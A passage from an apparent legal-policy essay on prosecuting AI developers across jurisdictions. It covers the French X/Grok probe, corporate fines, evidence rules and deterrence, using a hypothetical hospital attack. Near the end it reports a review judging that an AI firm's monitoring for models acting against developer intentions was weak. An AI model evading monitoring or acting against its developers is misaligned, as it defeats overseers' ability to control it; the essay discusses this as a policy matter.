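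Location matters more for offences that do not require harm. Suppose a country made it a crime to release a model without testing its filters. A developer that uploaded untested weights in California could argue that it had committed the whole offence there. Legislators can avoid this by punishing anyone who makes such a model available to people in their country, much as the EU's AI Act covers foreign providers.

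Section 130, Germany's offence of failing to supervise staff, is a less reliable basis for fining a foreign parent than for fining a German company. A director at the developer's headquarters should have checked the engineers' work there, so the failure to supervise happened abroad. The engineers' own offence may have had its result in Germany, but lawyers disagree about whether that means the director's failure also counts as committed in Germany.

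### The parent or the subsidiary

The easiest companies to reach are often the wrong defendants. When investigators searched X's French premises, the Parquet de Paris called employees as witnesses, but the three companies it wanted placed under formal investigation are all American. This choice fits the attribution rules, since a sales office probably had no part in designing or releasing Grok.

Including X.AI Holdings is harder to justify on the published facts. As in the textile case, a parent company is not guilty merely because it owns the offender.

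A group may also deal with its European customers through another company, as X does through X Internet, an Irish company. Such a company may hold users' data and receive their payments with no say over the model, so it can be useful to investigators even if it is innocent.

### Mergers and SpaceX

French courts used to treat a company that disappeared in a merger like a dead person, whom nobody can prosecute. The Cour de cassation abandoned this comparison in November 2020, because the absorbed company's business continues inside the buyer. Courts can now impose a fine or confiscation on the buyer for the absorbed company's earlier offences. The ruling covered only public limited companies and mergers after its date. In May 2024 the court extended the principle to private limited companies. If the companies merged to escape punishment, the limits on date and type of company do not apply,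 and the buyer can face any penalty the absorbed company could have faced.

These rulings do not apply to SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 if xAI still exists as a separate company. Prosecutors named xAI itself as a suspect three months after the purchase, which suggests they thought it was still separate. If they were right, xAI would remain the defendant, and SpaceX would be liable only for offences by its own organs or representatives, such as a decision about Grok after the purchase.

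If SpaceX dissolved xAI into itself, prosecutors could try to rely on the 2020 and 2024 rulings. SpaceX would object that the court based them on French and EU company law, under which the absorbing company takes over everything, whereas American law would govern this merger. The prosecutors could reply that a merger under American state law usually transfers liabilities too. Their argument seems better, but to accept it a court would have to extend a principle that is already hard to reconcile with the rule that people answer only for their own acts.

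### Suspects who stay away

Musk and Yaccarino could miss their interviews without penalty because the interviews were voluntary. They cannot block the judicial investigation by staying in the United States, because a judge can issue a warrant that takes the place of their appearance, as Reuters explained.

A French warrant would also make travel risky, because other EU countries would normally have to arrest the suspect and hand them over. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed in Paris in 2024. Uren (2026), in *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, doubts that Musk would have been arrested, since Durov is a French citizen and Musk has the US government's support, but would still advise him against visiting Paris. Extradition from the United States is unlikely, because its treaty with France does not oblige either country to surrender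 its own citizens and covers only conduct that is a serious offence in both.

French courts can try people and companies in their absence. A defendant who did not know about the hearing can have the case tried again. German courts generally cannot try an absent individual for a serious crime, but they can hold a hearing on fining a company that was summoned and sent nobody. A German court may therefore fine a foreign developer without trying the managers whose offence justifies the fine.

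Japan's case against the carmaker Nissan and its former chairman, Carlos Ghosn, shows how much a prosecution can depend on the defendant's presence in the country. Ghosn fled to Lebanon in 2019, and his trial has never begun. Nissan remained in Japan and was fined ¥200 million in 2022 for understating his pay in its financial reports. A foreign AI developer and its executives might all be outside the prosecuting country.

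### Requests for evidence and the American refusal

In the hospital case, the most important evidence would be the testers' report and the committee's minutes. A search of the local subsidiary might find copies, but a sales office has little reason to keep them. Investigators can ask the parent for them, as the French authorities did when they asked X for access to its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on users' posts. X said in July 2025 that it had not complied (Hendrix 2026, *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*).

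The usual next step is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to use its legal powers to obtain evidence. France and the United States have had a treaty on this since 1998. It allows a government to refuse if helping would harm its essential interests or if it considers the offence political.

The US Justice Department refused to help with the French investigation of X in a letter that Reuters dates to 17 April 2026, three days before the planned interviews. The Wall Street Journal saw the letter and reported its contents. The department rejected several requests, including attempts to compel interviews with Musk and X executives, according to Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026).

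The department gave two main reasons. It argued that France was using criminal law to "regulate a public square for the free expression of ideas and opinions", contrary to the US First Amendment's protection of free speech. It also accused France of trying to draw the United States into a politically charged case aimed at "wrongfully regulating through prosecution" a social media business.

The Paris prosecutors replied that they did not know about the letter and that the French constitution guarantees judicial independence (Sultan and Hummel, 2026, *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*). They added that the executives' absence would not stop the investigation.

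The free-speech argument is strong for Holocaust denial, which is generally lawful in the United States. It is weak for sexual images of children, which are criminal in both countries, and for sexual deepfakes, because a 2025 US statute made publishing them without consent a crime. A government that objected only to policing opinions could have helped with those parts of the case. The second reason is broader and could also apply to a prosecution over a patient's death if Washington saw the case as an attack on an American industry. But a refusal would be harder to defend there, because the case would concern a death and a failed safeguard rather than opinions.

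Chinese developers may be even harder to investigate. Chinese law forbids companies and individuals in China to give evidence to foreign criminal authorities without official permission, so an employee would need that permission to send the testers' report to foreign prosecutors. China also does not extradite its own citizens.

### The EU's electronic evidence rules

Since 18 August 2026, prosecutors and judges in most EU countries have been able to request some kinds of data without going through a foreign government. The EU's electronic evidence regulation lets them send an order directly to a service provider's establishment or legal representative in the EU, even if the data are on a server elsewhere. The provider normally has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency. Providers that offer their services in the EU must name a recipient for these orders, and those that refuse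 to comply can be fined up to 2% of their worldwide turnover.

The regulation clearly covers X, because its users communicate with each other. It covers a chatbot only if storing users' data is a defining part of the service, which is easier to argue if the chatbot keeps a history of conversations. Obtaining the contents of messages usually requires an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Causing death by negligence meets this threshold in France and Germany.

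In the hospital case, the regulation might therefore give investigators the user's conversation with the model, which could prove what the user did and that the model helped with the attack. It probably would not give them the testers' report, because it is meant for data about the use of a service, not a company's internal papers. It also cannot force an executive to answer questions. It therefore does little to help prove what the committee knew. If a provider objects that American law forbids the disclosure, a court in the country that issued the order has to weigh the conflict.

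### Collecting a fine

A foreign company with a valuable local business has good reasons to cooperate. When French judges placed the Swiss bank UBS under formal investigation in 2014 for suspected help with tax evasion, they required it to deposit €1.1 billion as security. UBS paid, fought the case for more than a decade and settled it in 2025. A developer with large sales in France would face similar pressure unless it was willing to leave the market.

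Even if the parent has no bank account in the country, the authorities may find other assets it owns there, such as its shares in the subsidiary or licence fees the subsidiary owes it. They cannot simply take the subsidiary's money to pay the parent's fine. They may also be able to collect the fine from the parent's assets in other EU countries, because member states must generally enforce each other's criminal fines, even against companies that could not be convicted under the enforcing state's law. German authorities could therefore have to collect a French criminal fine from a developer with assets in Germany.

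The United States will not collect the fine. American courts have refused to enforce other countries' criminal penalties since at least 1825, but they may enforce an order to compensate victims, which a French criminal court can make alongside the sentence. The patient's family might therefore recover money from the developer in California even if it never pays the fine, though the developer could contest the French court's jurisdiction or the fairness of the trial.

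The United States has also opposed non-criminal penalties. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking EU transparency rules. X Internet, X Holdings and Musk challenged the decision in the EU's General Court, and the United States applied in September 2026 to intervene on their side, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). A US official objected that the Commission was trying to reach American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction", quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US clashes with EU over $136 million fine*. That description fits X poorly, because X has millions of European users, but it would fit a developer that had only published weights on an American website.

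A state can still convict a developer that has no local staff, assets or paying customers, and issue warrants for individuals. Belgium fined Yahoo €44,000 for withholding user data, although the company had no office there, and Belgium's highest court upheld the fine in 2015. But Yahoo had Belgian users and advertising aimed at them, so it had business there to lose. A developer that earns nothing in the country can leave the fine unpaid, and its executives can avoid arrest by not travelling to countries that would hand them over. The state could order internet providers to block the model's download page, but copies people had already downloaded would keep working.

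## Penalties and their effect on safety practice

Even if the authorities can collect a fine, it may be too small to affect a developer's decisions. In the hospital case, a French court could fine the developer at most €225,000 for causing the patient's death by negligence.

### The maximum fine for one death

In France a company's maximum fine is five times an individual's. For causing a death by negligence, the maximum is €45,000 for an individual and €225,000 for a company, according to UNJF, an online law course for French universities. The multiplier applies even where another statute sets a lower maximum. The Cour de cassation (2018) applied it to uphold two €5,000 fines on a construction company that had argued they exceeded the maximum in the labour code.

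If the offender deliberately broke a specific safety duty set by statute or regulation, the maximum fine is €75,000 for an individual and €375,000 for a company. The French Senate listed almost the same maximums for individuals, in francs, when it considered the law of July 2000, so inflation has been reducing their real value for a quarter of a century.

Additional deaths do not raise the limit, because a court that convicts a company of several such offences in one trial can impose only one fine for them. Air France and Airbus therefore risked at most €225,000 each over flight 447, or less than €1,000 for each of the 228 people killed. Courts usually impose much less than the maximum. The Ministère de la Justice (2008) put the average fine on a company in 2005 at about €11,000, though this figure is old and includes minor offences.

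PwC Indonesia's *The New Indonesian Penal Code (KUHP Baru) (Vol. 2)* (2025) lists the eight categories of fine in Indonesia's Criminal Code, which range from 1 million to 50 billion rupiah. An individual who causes a death by negligence risks five years in prison or a category V fine of 500 million rupiah. A company's maximum fine depends on the prison term for the offence. If the term is less than seven years, as here, the maximum is category VI, or 2 billion rupiah (€100,000 at 20,000 rupiah to the euro). The minimum fine for a company is normally category IV, or €10,000.

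Since January 2026, Indonesian judges have also been able to increase a company's fine by up to 10% of its annual profit. As Putri explains, they can do so only when the fine is category VIII, the level for offences punishable by 20 years in prison, life imprisonment or the death penalty. Causing death by negligence is far below that level. A developer that made a loss in the year before the judgment would also pay nothing extra.

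In Germany the maximum punitive fine on a company for a manager's negligent crime is €5 million, which the 2026 bill would raise to €20 million. Japan and Italy could not fine the company, because neither country holds companies liable for this offence on the facts of the hospital case. If an Italian company breaks workplace safety rules and someone dies, the fine for the most serious breaches is 1,000 units of up to €1,549 each, or at most about €1.5 million.

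OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company's annualised revenue was more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical developer with yearly revenue of €20 billion, or about €38,000 a minute.

| Law | Calculation | Maximum fine in the hospital case | Time the developer needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5 × €45,000 | €225,000 | 6 minutes |
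| Germany, current law | Fixed cap | €5 million, plus removal of profit | 2 hours 11 minutes |
| Germany, under the bill | Fixed cap | €20 million, plus removal of profit | 8 hours 46 minutes |
| Japan | No dual liability clause | None | None |
| Indonesia | Category VI | About €100,000 | Less than 3 minutes |
| Italy | Offence not on the list | None | None |
| EU AI Act | 3% × €20 billion | €600 million | 11 days |

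### Fines under the AI Act

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, and also if the provider withholds information, gives false information, refuses access to the model or ignores an order to reduce a risk.

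The AI Act maximum in the table is more than 2,600 times the French criminal maximum, and the Commission does not have to show that anyone was hurt. It must still set a proportionate amount, considering how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice. A first fine is therefore unlikely to be close to the 3% maximum.

The same contrast exists outside AI. According to Mondaq, three recent EU directives, on environmental crime, sanctions violations and corruption, use the same benchmark for the most serious corporate offences, a maximum fine of at least €40 million or 5% of turnover. No similar directive covers negligent killing. A company in France can therefore face a much heavier fine for paying a bribe than for negligently causing hundreds of deaths.

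### Bans, closure, confiscation and publication

A ban on selling a model could cost a developer far more than any of these criminal fines. A French court can bar a company convicted of causing death by negligence from the activity that led to the offence, either permanently or for up to five years. It can also put the company under judicial supervision, confiscate property and publish the judgment. It can close the establishments involved only if the offender deliberately broke a safety duty. Publication was the most common of these extra penalties in the figures from the Ministère de la Justice.

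Indonesian courts can choose from more penalties. According to PwC Indonesia, they can revoke licences, freeze the business or close it for up to two years, permanently forbid certain acts, and dissolve the company. They can also order a company to perform a duty it neglected. For a developer, that might mean running the filter test it had skipped, which would protect future patients better than a fine of €100,000.

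German prosecutors can use a corporate fine to take away a company's profit, but not to ban its business. In Japan a fine is the only criminal penalty for a company, and Iwao considers Japanese fines low by international standards.

An episode in Italy suggests that a ban can put strong pressure on a developer, although the order came from the data protection authority and not a criminal court. At the end of March 2023, the authority restricted ChatGPT's use of Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check.

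### Avoiding double punishment

In the European Union, Article 50 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a second punishment for the same facts after a final conviction or acquittal. A regulator's fine can count as punishment if it is severe and meant to deter.

Volkswagen relied on this rule over its emissions software. Italy's competition authority had fined it €5 million in 2016, but the company was still appealing when it accepted the German fine of €1 billion in 2018. In September 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the Italian fine could not stand if both penalties punished the same facts, unless the two countries met strict conditions. Clear rules had to allow both penalties, the authorities had to coordinate their cases, and the total had to be proportionate.

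In the hospital case, the developer would argue that an AI Act fine for not testing the filter ruled out a French conviction over the same omission. The prosecution could reply that a second penalty is barred only if the facts are identical, and that the patient's death is not part of the AI Act breach. That is probably enough to allow both penalties. The overlap would be greater under Italy's new Article 437-bis, because that offence can consist of the same failure to adopt safety measures for which a regulator has already fined the provider of a high-risk system.

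Outside the EU, no general rule prevents a second country from punishing the same company, so Indonesia could fine a developer that France had already convicted. The patient's family can claim compensation in addition to any fine. In Germany, a corporate fine rules out a separate confiscation order against the company for the same offence, so the authorities cannot take the same profit twice.

### Settlements

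Since 2016 French prosecutors have been able to settle some cases through a public-interest agreement (*convention judiciaire d'intérêt public*). The company pays a fine of up to 30% of its average annual turnover over the previous three years, and may have to compensate victims and improve its compliance programme under supervision. A judge must approve the agreement. The company avoids a conviction, but prosecutors can still charge its managers.

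The agreement is available for corruption, tax fraud and certain other financial offences. Parliament extended it to environmental offences in December 2020 but excluded offences against people, so the developer in the hospital case could not use it to settle a charge of causing death by negligence. This limit can affect how much a company pays. In January 2020, Airbus paid about €2.1 billion under such an agreement to settle a French bribery investigation, more than 9,000 times the maximum fine for the deaths on flight 447.

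France also has a simpler settlement for less serious cases, in which a company admits responsibility through its representative and pays a fine of up to five times the maximum for an individual. This procedure also excludes causing death by negligence. French Business Law, a site with English translations of French statutes, reproduces the provision.

The exclusions prevent a company from paying to avoid a public trial over a death, but they also give it less reason to hand over evidence early. The appeal court's judgment on flight 447 came almost 17 years after the crash, and the companies' further appeals have prolonged the case.

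Indonesia's new procedure code allows deferred prosecution for companies and does not seem to limit it to financial or environmental offences. Prosecutors can suspend a case while the company compensates victims, cooperates and improves its controls. A court must approve the agreement, and the case resumes if the company breaks it. Seven Stones Indonesia says the code also allows restorative justice for companies, for example after a first offence if they repair the harm and correct its cause. Many of the necessary regulations were unfinished in January 2026, so it was unclear what a developer would have to disclose or how much credit it would receive.

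### The expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money takes a precaution if it costs less than the penalties it can expect to avoid. In symbols, it takes the precaution if

C < (p₀ − p₁) × q × F

where C is the cost of the precaution, p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of a death without and with it, q is the probability of conviction after a death, and F is the fine.

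Suppose that testing the filter properly costs €150,000 and reduces the probability of a fatal attack from 5% to 1%. Suppose also that prosecutors would win a conviction in 30% of cases. Testing then saves the developer 0.04 × 0.30 × F, or 1.2% of the fine:

- €1,200 with Indonesia's maximum of €100,000;
- €2,700 with France's maximum of €225,000;
- €60,000 with Germany's current maximum of €5 million; and
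- €240,000 with the €20 million in the German bill.

On these invented numbers, testing would pay for itself only if the fine exceeded €12.5 million, so the German reform makes a difference. The French fine is too low even if conviction were certain, since 0.04 × €225,000 is only €9,000.

The result changes if the test also delays the launch by a week and the delay costs €10 million in profit. The fine would then have to exceed about €846 million to make skipping the test unprofitable, which is more than the AI Act maximum for this developer. But the Commission can fine a developer for skipping the test before anyone dies. A 5% risk of a €600 million fine is an expected loss of €30 million, about three times the combined cost of the test and the delay. Penalties for skipping precautions can therefore deter much better than equally large penalties for rare accidents.

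Real developers have reasons besides the fine to be careful. They may have to pay compensation, they may lose customers, their managers may face prison, and most of their staff do not want to cause deaths. The calculation covers only the fine, which in France and Indonesia adds almost nothing to those reasons.

### Why a fine can discourage monitoring

In Becker's model, the authorities control the probability of conviction. A company can also affect this probability, because its records and investigations may provide the evidence against it. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), by the American legal scholars Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman, examines how this changes a company's incentive to monitor its employees. Under the simplest form of strict liability, a company pays the same fine for an employee's offence regardless of what it did to prevent or reveal the offence. Monitoring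 then lowers the company's expected fines by preventing some offences, but raises them by making the authorities more likely to discover the rest.

Suppose a company's employees commit ten offences a year and the authorities discover 10% of them. If the fine is €1 million for each discovered offence, the company pays an average of €1 million a year. It then introduces monitoring, which reduces the offences to six but creates records that raise the discovery rate to 30%. The average annual fine becomes 6 × 0.30 × €1 million = €1.8 million. Monitoring has prevented four offences but increased the company's average fines by €800,000 a year, in addition to the cost of the programme. Doubling the fine for each offence would double that increase to €1.6 million and make monitoring even less attractive.

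Arlen and Kraakman's solution combines a high basic fine with reductions for companies that monitor their staff, report offences and cooperate. If good monitoring and reporting reduced the fine by 60%, the company in the example would pay €720,000 on average. This is €280,000 less than it would pay without monitoring, so the programme would be worthwhile if it cost less than €280,000. The company would still pay a fine for each discovered offence, so it would still have a reason to prevent offences.

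Several countries give companies credit for compliance or cooperation, but not always in the cases where an AI developer would need it. Japan's competition authority reduces its non-criminal penalties for companies that cooperate, and Iwao expects a 2019 reform to encourage more of them to help investigators. In 2017 the Bundesgerichtshof held that German courts must take compliance measures into account when they set a corporate fine. The 2026 German bill would write this into statute, but according to Mondaq it sets no fixed discount, so a company can't calculate in advance how much cooperation would reduce its fine. Courts in Italy and Spain can acquit a company because of its compliance programme, but those countries' corporate criminal liability laws don't cover the negligent killing of a patient.

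French courts can impose less than the maximum fine, but where the maximum is €225,000, a developer can save no more than that. It would not hand over a damaging test report to save that amount if the report might lead to a ban or larger compensation claims. France would need higher maximum fines before credit for handing over evidence could have much influence.

The theory mainly concerns offences by employees whom the company could catch. In the hospital case, the company's leadership made the dangerous decision. If a developer received a large discount on its penalty just for commissioning the testers' report, its release committee could discover a danger, ignore it and still pay less. The discount should therefore depend on whether the developer acted on what it learned.

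### Effects on particular safety practices

Testing before release is vulnerable to the problem that Arlen and Kraakman describe, because a test can produce proof of danger. But a court can also find a developer negligent for skipping a test that a careful developer would have done, and the Commission can fine it for the same failure. The incentive to avoid testing is strongest for unusual dangers that no standard requires developers to examine. Outsiders are also least likely to find these dangers, so credit for voluntary tests would be particularly useful.

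Incident reports help other developers avoid the same failure, but the company that reports bears the legal risk. The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but the AI Office cannot easily punish a developer for hiding an incident nobody else has noticed. EU aviation law offers a partial model. Under its 2014 rules on incident reporting, member states must not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they learn of only through the reports. The protection does not override national criminal law, and it excludes deliberate misconduct and very serious carelessness. A similar rule for AI could protect an engineer who promptly reports a mistake without protecting a committee that ignored the danger.

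Monitoring how people use a model produces records that could prove, for example, how a user attacked a hospital. A developer worried only about conviction might delete them after a few days. Deleting them may help the defence in countries such as Spain, where the prosecution must prove that the company's controls were defective, but it hurts the defence in countries such as Japan, where the company must prove that it took due care. Legislators could set a minimum storage period, though keeping conversations longer also increases the risk to users' privacy.

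Withdrawing a model can look like an admission that it was dangerous. A sensible sentencing rule would lower the fine for prompt withdrawal, and the German bill takes a similar approach by considering measures the company takes after an offence. The Commission can also request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model. A developer that fears losing revenue will probably try a narrower measure first, such as blocking requests about hacking, and it should still get credit if that measure stops the danger.

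Giving safety staff authority over releases adds little to wages, but the resulting delays may be very expensive. The calculation above suggests that a fine for the death would rarely justify that expense. Reducing the penalty for developers with an independent safety team might help, provided the developer had to show that the team had used its authority. A court could ask how often the team had postponed a launch, what happened when executives disagreed with it, and whether it could see the original test results.

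### Risk reports as proof of knowledge

Developers of the most capable models now publish reports on the risks those models pose. In a criminal case, such a report can show what the company knew and when, and why it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

An outside review can add to that evidence. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developer's intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, though mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect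 a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If one of these models later caused a death because monitoring failed, a prosecutor could use the review to show that Anthropic had been warned about its monitoring. The withheld examples might be even more useful, since they could describe specific failures that managers knew about. Anthropic would find it harder to argue that its methods were obviously sufficient.

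But the review would not prove that anyone foresaw that particular death. It concerns misalignment, whereas the model in the hospital case gave a criminal the help he asked for. Even in a case about misalignment, a statement that monitoring has weaknesses would be about as general as the JR West presidents' knowledge that trains can derail on curves. The testers' report in the hospital case is much stronger evidence, because it names the danger, the target and the kind of help the model gives. METR's agreement that the risk was low would also help the defence, since it suggests that releasing or using the models was not plainly reckless.

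A risk report can also protect a developer by recording the tests it ran, the doubts it considered and the reasons for its decision. If the reasoning was sound given what was known, the report supports a defence of permitted risk. The report becomes a legal danger to the developer when the company records a warning and does not act on it, or publishes reassurances that its internal documents contradict.

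Avoiding written warnings would help individuals more than the company. Without the testers' report, prosecutors would find it harder to prove that a committee member had accepted the danger or, in France, had committed a serious fault. But ordinary negligence is enough to convict the company in France, and a court could find that a careful developer would have discovered the danger. The company would then still be liable and, without written warnings, would lack its best evidence of care.

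### How serious the side effects are

Critics predict that criminal penalties will lead developers to test less and write less down. This is a real risk where testing and reporting are voluntary and the authorities give no credit for them. The risk is smaller in the EU, where leaving out a required test can itself lead to a fine of 3% of turnover. It is also hard to build a large model without written records, because hundreds of engineers need to know what their colleagues have found. Staff are more likely to become careful about what they write. They may call a dangerous result "unexpected", send it through lawyers, or discuss its implications only in meetings.

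Paper compliance is harder to prevent. A developer can produce thousands of pages of policies more easily than it can delay a profitable launch, and a judge may not be able to tell a good evaluation from one that only looks impressive. SZA advises companies to document how their controls work in practice, including how they respond to reports. For AI, the best evidence would be a decision the developer made against its commercial interest, such as postponing a launch after a bad test. Courts would probably also need outside experts with access to the model.

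Developers might leave countries with severe penalties. DIHK makes a related objection to the German bill, arguing that higher fines increase compliance costs and make companies less competitive. In July 2024 Meta said that it would not release an upcoming multimodal model in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation. That decision concerned regulation in general and data protection in particular, so it is weak evidence of how developers would respond to criminal penalties. A fine of €225,000 would not drive a developer out of the French market, but a five-year sales ban or the prospect of prison for executives might. Users would then avoid the model's risks but also lose its benefits. Clear standards of care would do more than lower fines to keep developers from leaving, because a developer could find out in advance what it had to do.

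### Evidence on deterrence

The most thorough review of the evidence, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson et al., 2014), found no consistent deterrent effect from punitive sanctions alone. This systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration combined studies of how laws, penalties and regulation affect offending by companies and their staff. Offending fell most consistently in studies where authorities combined several measures, such as inspections, education and penalties. The review mainly shows that there was no good evidence that heavy fines work without other enforcement. It does not prove that they are useless, because the studies differed widely in method and quality.

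In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared companies that California's workplace safety agency had randomly selected for inspection with similar companies that it had not selected. They reported 9.4% fewer injuries at the inspected companies. Because the agency chose companies at random, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of accident figures before and after a new law.

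Publicity can also have a large effect on safety practice. From 2009 the US workplace safety regulator issued press releases about penalties above a certain amount. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared what happened after penalties just above and just below that amount. A press release led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. The regulator would have needed about 210 inspections to achieve the same improvement. This supports publishing the judgment as a penalty, particularly in France, where the fines are small.

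Frontier developers may respond differently, because there are few of them and every serious incident already makes international news. The public would therefore learn little from a court-ordered notice, though other developers could learn from a detailed judgment which precautions had failed. Damage to reputation also depends on who the victims are. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluting companies lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties and related costs, with little sign that customers or business partners imposed a further loss. Pollution mostly harms people who do no business with the polluter. The hospital patient was not the developer's customer either, so its customers might keep buying a model that had never harmed them.

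No study has measured whether criminal penalties make AI developers act more safely. Serious accidents are rare, so the first convictions will not show whether they do. Petzsche and Bohn expect that it will become clear only in practice whether the German reform works. Researchers could learn more quickly by tracking precautions, such as how often developers postpone a launch after a bad test result, how soon they report incidents, and whether their filters stop attacks that testers have already found.
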